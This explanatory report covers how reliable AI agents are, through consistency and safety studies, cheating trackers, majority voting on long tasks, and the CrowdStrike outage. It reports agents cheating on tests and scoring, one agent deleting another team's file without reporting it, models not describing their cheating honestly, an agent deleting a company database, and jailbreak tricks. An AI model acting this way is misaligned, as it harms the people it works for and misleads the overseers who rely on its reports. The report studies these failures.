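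The team ran the agents on two existing tests. GAIA tasks require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has a short factual answer. The team used 165 of them. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or issues refunds, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

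The researchers ran every task five times to measure consistency, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task has an outcome consistency of (2p − 1)² on that task. Five successes score 1, four out of five score 0.36 and three out of five score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent. The researchers also compared the kinds of action in each run, their order, and the time and money the agent used.

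Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail with timeouts and other errors, changed the format of dates and field names, and had another model reword the instructions as a hurried user might, with typos and abbreviations.

For predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration compares those ratings with the success rate. Discrimination is the probability that the agent gave a higher rating to a task it got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check.

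To measure safety, the team had a language model read the record of each run and look for violations, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. The harm score covers the other tasks and depends on the worst violation in each, scored 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for severity. Risk is the chance of a violation times its average severity, which is expected loss measured on a severity scale instead of in money.

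### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 models in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averaged over the two tests. Every measure except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tasks completed correctly | 17% | 80% |
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | 0.55 | 0.87 |
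| | Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Similar time and cost | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Harm score | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The overall reliability score, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because a rare disaster could go unnoticed in a good average. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily on both tests, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest it may be easier to behave consistently in τ-bench, where the agent has a limited set of actions, than on the open web.

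Reliability rises less than accuracy between the least accurate model and the most accurate, but the raw scores exaggerate the difference. Even the least accurate model scored 0.69 for reliability, helped by its robustness to faults, so there was less room for improvement. The error rate falls from 83% to 20%, about a quarter as high, while the shortfall from a perfect reliability score of 1 falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

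Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. One model with an accuracy of 28% scored 0.76 for overall consistency, almost the same as the most accurate model, which scored 0.77. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways of attempting a task, which makes their runs differ more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which can matter. If an agent sometimes charges a card before checking the stock, an interruption between the two steps may leave a customer paying for an item that is out of stock.

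The outcome scores are more encouraging than the study's overall message. The most accurate model would have scored about 0.5 for outcome consistency over five runs if it had an 80% chance of success on every task. It scored 0.85, so most of its failures came from tasks it failed repeatedly. A company could find many of these tasks by testing the model several times on the company's own work, and could then give them to someone else.

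The agents are not much help in finding their own errors. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved on GAIA and has worsened in some of the newest. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings did not distinguish failed tasks from successful ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This weakens the safeguard of letting an agent act when it is confident and sending everything else to a person.

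Most agents recovered well from broken tools but were more sensitive to the wording of a request. Some of that sensitivity may be reasonable, since rewording can change the meaning. In one of the study's sample paraphrases, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", which an airline might well treat differently. The main results used a different set of paraphrases, but those could also change the meaning of a request.

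The newest models broke the fewest rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But on the tracker, ten of the 15 models have a harm score of 0.5 or less, which means that when they broke a rule, the worst violation in the task was on average of medium severity or higher.

### Corrections, limits and the case against the study

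The February version made agents look less consistent than they were. Its formula overestimated how much the results of five runs varied, so any task with both successes and failures scored zero. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The corrected range was 55% to 87%. Four readers had independently spotted the mistake.

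The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file that the agents could open, and agents often went straight to a website that hosted a copy of them. Rabanser and colleagues closed these loopholes for the final version. The general pattern remained after both corrections, and on GAIA the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study includes none of the models that led the field at the end of 2026.

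The study's two tests cover a narrow sample of what agents do, and its 26 airline tasks are few. Each test used only one scaffold (the software that runs a model in a loop with its tools), and another might give quite different results. The safety scores depend on the judgement of a language model, which makes mistakes. Running models at temperature 0 may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The study also leaves out deliberate attacks. The choice of measures is partly subjective, although the team fixed the list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it.

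A more basic objection is that improving accuracy will also make agents reliable, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy but think current agents are far from it. For unsupervised agents whose mistakes would be serious, they estimate that reliability would stop being a separate concern only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day would then fail between once a day and once every 100 days on average.

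They also acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They expect slower progress because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. This prediction seems plausible, but two years of data are not enough to show whether it is right.

### Measurements from late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

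OpenAI's measure counts a task as a failure if the agent needed help, even if the help took a researcher ten minutes and no harm resulted. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over, so if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting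 the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so two models from the same company can differ more than two from different companies. A buyer who knew only that AI agents cheat would know very little about how often a particular model does.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures cheating, but defines it as any shortcut to the goal that falls outside a task's scope or breaks its rules. In its hacking tests, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When AISI asked models about their cheating attempts afterwards, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. The models may sometimes have misunderstood the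 rules, but an agent's own report is still a poor way to detect cheating.

| Source | What it counts | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Correct answers or database changes | Web research and airline service | 17% to 80% success |
| OpenAI | Tasks finished without help | Its own two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46% success |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | 25 scenarios with ordinary tasks | 0.8% to 62.8% cheating |
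| AISI | Runs with forbidden shortcuts | Hacking tests | 9.1% and 14.1% for the two models above |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they count different events in different kinds of work. An agent can cheat and still succeed, as when it copies the right answer from a website on an unprotected version of GAIA, or it can fail every task without cheating. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of AISI's runs, but subtracting that from its accuracy in the Princeton tests would not show how much of its work is both honest and correct.

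### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a model has no single reliability that a better benchmark could reveal. Zhao uses the traditional engineering definition, in which reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. For software, those conditions include what users ask for and how often, which engineers call the operational profile. Two people can run the same software and have very different failure rates because only one keeps triggering a fault.

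In OpenAI's figures, the success rate is 79% for checks on training runs and 25% for inference code. A researcher whose tasks are nine-tenths checks and one-tenth inference code can expect a success rate of about 74% (0.9 × 79% + 0.1 × 25%). A colleague with the opposite mix can expect about 30%, so the company's average would be of little use to either of them.

Reliability depends on how a person uses a model as well as what they use it for. The Working Prototype describes research by Microsoft and Salesforce in which 15 models took part in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance fell from around 90% when the user supplied all the information at once to around 65% when the user supplied it over several turns. People who write long, complete requests may therefore find the same assistant considerably more reliable than people who don't.

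Zhao also distinguishes between testing to find faults and testing to decide whether a system is good enough to use. A driving instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner wants to see something closer to ordinary driving. Most benchmarks are like the driving lesson, because their designers choose hard tasks. They are good at exposing weaknesses, but their failure rates may be far from what users experience.

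The number of known faults is an equally poor guide. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

Zhao proposes instead that a company test a specific claim. In the paper's example, a company accepts an assistant for billing disputes only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure, such as wrong billing advice or the disclosure of private information. If the test conversations are independent and typical of the company's customers, 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations, so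 this testing is practical for everyday errors but hardly for rare disasters. The result can also become out of date if the model, its instructions or the customers change.

Zhao proposes a research programme and has not yet validated the whole method, but the central argument is convincing and the Princeton results support it. GPT-5.5 scores 0.89 for reliability on one test and 0.79 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Published scores are still useful for choosing which models to try, especially when they separate types of task, as OpenAI's do.

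### Comparison with people

People and businesses are unreliable too. Deliveries arrive late, clerks mistype account numbers, and two members of staff give different answers to the same question. A company that replaces such a process with an agent should compare the two, and an agent that fails 5% of the time is better than a department that fails 10% of the time if the failures are equally harmful. The Princeton study doesn't make this comparison. Rabanser and colleagues note that people typically score above 90% on GAIA, but they didn't give anyone the same task five times or reword the instructions, so the study has no human scores for consistency or robustness.

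The usual reply is that organisations understand human failures better. They know from long experience how staff go wrong and have introduced second signatures, audits and supervision in response, whereas machine mistakes often follow different patterns. Vinay (2025) writes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that the behaviour of language models in production "remains poorly understood", and lists 15 ways systems built on them fail. Several produce no error message. For instance, a model can lose an early instruction when a conversation outgrows the amount of text it can process, and carry on without it.

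This reply is right about the present, but it concerns what companies know about agents rather than how often agents err, and it will weaken as companies gain experience with them. It is also weaker for narrow jobs than for broad ones. An airline probably knows how often its staff refund the wrong amount, and it could measure an agent on the same requests within weeks. If the agent had access to the whole booking system, the airline would have a harder time listing everything the agent might do that no employee ever has.

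## A million-step task completed without an error

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error (0.99¹⁰⁰). Its chance of completing a million steps without an error, written as a decimal, has more than 4,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. An agent that errs once in 1,000 steps would still practically never complete a million without an error. To have an even chance, an agent could err only about once in 1.4 million steps.

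*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin completed a task of just over a million steps without a mistake, even though the small model they used gets roughly one step in 1,000 wrong. They had the model answer each step several times and accepted an answer only when it came up clearly more often than any other, so they did not need to improve the model itself.

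### How errors add up over a long task

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that every step is equally risky and that an error at one step doesn't affect the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls this "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

Errors often cluster, which makes perfect runs more common than multiplying per-step success rates suggests. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of its steps overall, but all the errors fall in one run out of ten. It will complete 90% of its 100-step tasks perfectly, while multiplication predicts 37%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found clustered errors in ALFWorld, a simulated household, where multiplication underestimated the reliability of both models tested at every length beyond a few steps.

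Agents can get worse as a task goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from their first error. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which tested ten models on tasks of different lengths, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks. At a constant error rate per step, that implies a 33% success rate on tasks four times as long, but the model completed only 22%. The paper attributes the gap to mistakes that persist from one step to the next. That can't be the whole explanation, because concentrating the same number of mistakes in fewer runs would leave more runs without any. The risk per step must also have gone up, or the longer tasks were harder in other ways.

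One likely reason for the decline is that an agent's earlier output stays in the text the model processes at each step, and models become less reliable as that text grows. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this by starting afresh at every step.

### The puzzle and the method

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Researchers at Apple had already tested leading models on the puzzle. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that the models solved small versions perfectly but failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

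Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt gave the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it alone. The model replied with a move and the resulting position, and the next call started from that position. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a language model could carry out a very long plan when a single error would ruin it.

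The software collected at least three replies for each step and continued until one answer had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. In early trials, the team had used a program that repaired malformed replies, but bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning. Length was another sign, as replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. One reply treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

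The team chose a model by estimating error rates on a sample of steps and calculating the cost of the whole puzzle. Among the proprietary models, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini was by far the cheapest for the whole task, saving thousands of dollars. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but its hosting service was less dependable, so the researchers used gpt-4.1-mini. By their formula, the vote needed about 3.15 million usable replies, around three times as many as answering each step once would need.

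### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose the replies are independent and each is right with probability p. Suppose also that all the wrong replies agree, which is the worst case, because wrong votes are less likely to win when they are split.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. If it contains n wrong votes, it contains n + k right ones, so its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, with probability pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ, whatever n is. Since every win for the right answer has a mirror image of this kind, the wrong answer's overall chance of winning is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the right answer's. The two chances add up to 1, so

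chance of choosing correctly = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table shows the result for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong choices | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically none |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically none |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |

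With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, closer to that of gpt-4.1-mini, a lead of three leaves only about 0.001 expected errors.

In this example, each extra vote in the required lead divides the number of errors by 99. A task 99 times as long, with over 100 million steps, would therefore need a lead only one vote larger to have the same chance of finishing without an error. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

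The accuracy of each reply matters much more. To have a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, a model that is right 99% of the time needs a lead of four votes, which takes about four replies per step. At 90% accuracy, it needs a lead of eight and about ten replies, and at 60%, a lead of 42 and about 210 replies. At 50%, voting doesn't help, and below that it makes the result worse.

Small steps are important for the same reason. If each reply covered 1,000 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get the whole sequence right about once in 23,000 replies, and voting would require several such correct replies.

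### What happened in the run

The system solved the puzzle with no errors. The first three votes settled the great majority of steps, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially with each round, as the theory predicts. This pattern is better evidence of the system's reliability than the perfect result, since we can learn little from one successful run about how often the system would succeed.

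Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The third peg held a stack with disk 2 on top and disk 14 at the bottom. In the sample wrong replies, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and tried to put disk 13 on it. These replies had the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position in two different ways, so they counted as two answers and split the votes for that move. A simple program that checked the rules would have rejected both.

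The errors were not completely independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, gpt-4.1-mini never failed on the same step in both runs, which suggests that the errors didn't come from a fixed set of hard steps. But if the errors in the full puzzle had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when the software repaired malformed replies or allowed very long ones, and on fewer when it discarded those replies.

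### Steps a model keeps getting wrong

Voting can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same ahead-by-three vote on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board. The model o4-mini succeeded in 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), 16% with 12 (168 moves) and none with 13 (195 moves).

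The voting method that completed a million moves in one puzzle failed within 200 moves in another. Every step was easy in the Towers of Hanoi, while Checkers Jumping had a few "hard steps" where o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, even though it made almost no errors on most steps. At the hard steps, it typically miscounted a long row of identical pieces and left one out. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten reduces that to 2%.

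*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version of this for majority voting. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong result approaches the chance of meeting a question on which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, shared errors increase the number of votes needed but don't prevent the majority from reaching the right answer. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well voting will work, because the outcome depends on the steps where the model is least accurate.

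Pushkin and Abbé recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its replies disagreed. They combined predictions that started from the current position and from the one before it, since a move that is hard to get right on its own may be easier as part of a sequence. This raised o4-mini's success rate to 100%, 56% and 76% on the three puzzle sizes. On the largest, the method used nearly five times as many tokens as voting alone. It also works only when some replies disagree. On the longest puzzles for two other models, unanimous wrong answers were so common that the researchers had to sample 70 replies per step to find any disagreement.

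### Whether different models make different mistakes

The hard steps in Checkers Jumping mostly differed from model to model, which suggests that a mixed group of models could outvote any one model's mistakes. Studies of other tasks give less support for this idea.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two large collections of test results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for models having the same developer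 or a similar size. Better models may therefore gain less from voting, as well as needing it less.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that were checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of answers. An error correlation of 0 means errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always occur together. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority vote of three replies was hardly more accurate than a single reply. Among open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. Under Li and Hai's formula for identical voters, if each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority vote of an unlimited number of models would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

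These results look quite different from the Towers of Hanoi trial runs, where repeated errors were rare, probably because the mistakes are of a different kind. A second attempt is unlikely to repeat a slip such as losing track of a disk, but a false belief about a fact will still be there. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict how individuals would vote, is an extreme case. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, so extra runs added almost nothing.

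By a common formula, n voters with correlation ρ are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of up to 0.96 between the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in stock-market predictions. At that correlation, the three were worth 1.03 independent voters, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time instead of the 64.9% expected with independent errors. Forecasting and trading are hard tests because an unexpected event makes everyone wrong at once, so the correlations for routine work could well be lower.

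A simple vote also counts every model's answer equally, however accurate the model is. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 90.5% of the time and the weakest model 57.7%. If weaker models make the same mistakes, they can outvote a better one that has the right answer, so a group can do worse than its best member.

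### Work without a fixed plan

The Towers of Hanoi task came with a complete plan and steps of equal size. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the models split the problem into parts themselves, voting on the split as well as on the answers. With a large enough vote, this version multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. This extends the result only modestly, because multiplication still has exact answers and splits easily into parts.

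Tax decisions are less regular. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, varied the number of agents that shared the work of deciding how value-added tax applies to a transaction. The least divided arrangement produced 49 wrong results, two intermediate ones produced 34 each, and the most divided produced 46. In 39 of those 46, the first error came at the final step, where an agent had to reconcile the others' findings without having seen the whole case. Dividing the work more finely made each step easier but moved some of the difficulty to combining the results.

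Voting also requires answers that software can compare. It can check whether two puzzle moves match, but two good replies to a complaint will rarely use the same words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another model to check whether two answers mean the same thing, though this would introduce errors of its own.

Voting can make some kinds of work highly reliable even when the individual replies are not. Copying figures from thousands of forms into a database is a good candidate, since each entry is a separate step with one right answer, and most errors are likely to be slips. Voting can also take place before anything irreversible happens. An agent that issues refunds could propose the amount and the account three times and send the money only if all three proposals matched, rather than retrying after a payment has gone to the wrong person. Voting offers much less protection against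 a misunderstanding. If a model interprets "tidy up the folder" as permission to delete the old drafts, it will probably do so in all three replies, and the drafts will be deleted despite the vote.

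## The CrowdStrike outage and how conventional software fails

Identical copies of a conventional program all give the same answer, even when it is wrong, so taking a vote among them is useless. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hundreds of hospitals lost some of their digital services. The software was deterministic and the crash did not involve a language model, so the outage is a baseline for how badly ordinary software can fail.

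### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. A program called the sensor runs on each machine, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it files that describe new methods of attack. The files contain patterns rather than program code, and the sensor compares these patterns with activity on the computer. Falcon also includes AI models, but they are separate from this part of the product.

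CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024, the company added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. Its definition listed 21 values to compare with patterns, but the sensor supplied only 20. In the first files, the pattern for the 21st value was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a specific 21st value. When the sensor tried to read that value, it read memory past the end of the list and crashed.

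In most programs, a mistake like this crashes only that program. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor nearly everything on the computer and start early enough to catch malicious software that loads before other programs. When code in the kernel reads an invalid address, Windows stops the whole machine. The sensor's access to the kernel determined how much harm a mistake could do, just as an agent's permissions do.

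### Why testing missed the fault

CrowdStrike tested the new feature with 12 automated cases on every supported version of Windows, but all 12 had a wildcard in the 21st position. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the feature also passed a stress test on 5 March, and the company released four sets of patterns in March and April that worked as expected. A separate program, the validator, checked each new file before release. It passed the faulty one because its developers had assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 values.

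The company relied on the March stress test, the validator and the earlier successes when it released the July file. None of these was evidence about a specific pattern in the 21st position, because nobody had tried one. The mismatch was present in customers' sensors for 142 days without crashing any of them. Because the software was deterministic, the same file would always have the same effect, but the success of earlier files didn't show what a different file would do.

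### Why 8.5 million machines failed together

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Any Windows computer that had a recent version of the sensor and received the file in that time was at risk. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release pattern files in stages, because they were meant for responding quickly to new attacks.

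Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were broad because many of those machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. According to Fortune (2024), CrowdStrike's customers included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

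Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for repairing machines by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were online again.

### What the outage cost

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The outage disrupted 124 of the 499 companies, including every airline. Affected companies lost an average of $44 million each, and Claims Journal (2024) gives a range from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Health care had the largest losses of any sector, at $1.94 billion, followed by banking at $1.15 billion, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*. Parametrix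 expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the total losses.

These figures come from a financial model, and Parametrix sells insurance against this kind of outage. But they leave out smaller companies, most of the world outside the United States, and knock-on effects on other businesses, so the full cost was probably higher.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to a company filing that BTW Media quotes. Delta's own figures for its costs, reported by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), add up to $550 million. Delta sued CrowdStrike, and the dispute was still going on a year after the outage. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports that scans of internet-facing systems detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than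 two days.

Companies had bought Falcon to reduce their risk. Parametrix points out that choosing the same product concentrated that risk, because one mistake by CrowdStrike could stop them all at once.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every field with a specific pattern as well as a wildcard. It also hired two outside companies to review its code. VentureBeat describes a new laboratory that tests thousands of combinations of operating systems, kernels and hardware.

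These measures make faults less likely. To limit the damage from any that still get through, CrowdStrike now sends each new pattern file to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. If the July file had gone to 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Releasing files in stages limits the damage even from faults nobody predicted. It also delays protection against new attacks for most customers, but CrowdStrike now lets them choose when to install the files, so they can decide for themselves whether the delay is worthwhile.

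### Software, people and assistants compared

CrowdStrike's root-cause report describes the accident as "now incapable of recurring". The company could write that because its engineers had found the exact cause and added a check that works for any file. Developers of language models can rarely be so definite. After retraining a model that invents references, they can confirm that it no longer does so on the requests they try, but a different wording or the next version of the model may bring the problem back.

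The October 2025 essay "Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI" discusses this difference. One of the beliefs is that AI will become more reliable with age, as old software has. The essay's author clarified in a discussion on the forum Hacker News, reproduced on the site frontpage, that code in use for 20 years tends to be more reliable than new code because people have had time to find and fix its faults. Language models have also become more accurate over the years, but mainly because developers replaced old models with better ones rather than fixing the old models' faults one by one.

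| | Conventional software | People | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cause of a failure | A mistake in the code or settings | Tiredness, distraction or lack of knowledge | What the model learned in training, or a misread request |
| Can someone reproduce it? | Usually, with the same input and conditions | Seldom exactly | Sometimes, but small changes in wording can alter the result |
| Does a fix last? | Usually, for that particular fault | Partly, since people forget and staff leave | Uncertain for the model, better for the software around it |
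| Is it visible? | A crash is, a wrong calculation may not be | Often, because people hesitate or admit doubt | Often not, because wrong answers read like right ones |
| How far does it spread? | To every copy that gets the same input | Usually to one person's work | To every copy of the model in similar situations |

The last row needs qualification. An agent that deletes a database, as happened at the software company PocketOS, harms one company and its customers, but a faulty change to a widely used model could harm many companies on the same day. Agents differ in their tools and instructions, so the same flaw might not appear everywhere, but it would be harder to recognise as a single flaw than the one that caused 8.5 million identical crashes.

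Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones more importantly in how strange they are than in how frequent or serious they are. People tend to go wrong at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, and is likely to admit knowing little calculus. Organisations have built safeguards around such patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers because people lose concentration, and hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' mistakes are spread evenly across subjects and come with no sign of doubt, so a model that understands what makes a product profitable might still forget what money is.

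The claim that errors are scattered evenly now looks too strong. In the Princeton tests, the most accurate model failed repeatedly on the same tasks, and o4-mini kept making errors at the same few steps of a puzzle. Models also decline some questions they can't answer. But they still fail where a person wouldn't expect them to. Someone who could plan nearly 200 moves of a board game would not usually lose count of a row of identical pieces. A company can find such weak spots by testing, but its experience with human staff is little help in predicting them.

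Schneier and Sanders also point out similarities between models and people. The wording of a survey question can change people's answers, much as the wording of a prompt changes a model's. Some tricks for getting models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people, though others would not, such as spelling out a dangerous question in a picture made of typed symbols.

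### When an agent tries to repair a failure

Assistants could also change what happens after conventional software fails. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane to let AI agents respond first to outages and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects some companies to do this and thinks it will work in many cases, but worries about complicated outages in which the agents fail to detect that they are stuck. The agents might try a repair that makes matters worse, then try another. The people who step in would then have to understand the agents' changes as well as the original fault, and might even have to work against agents that are still making changes.

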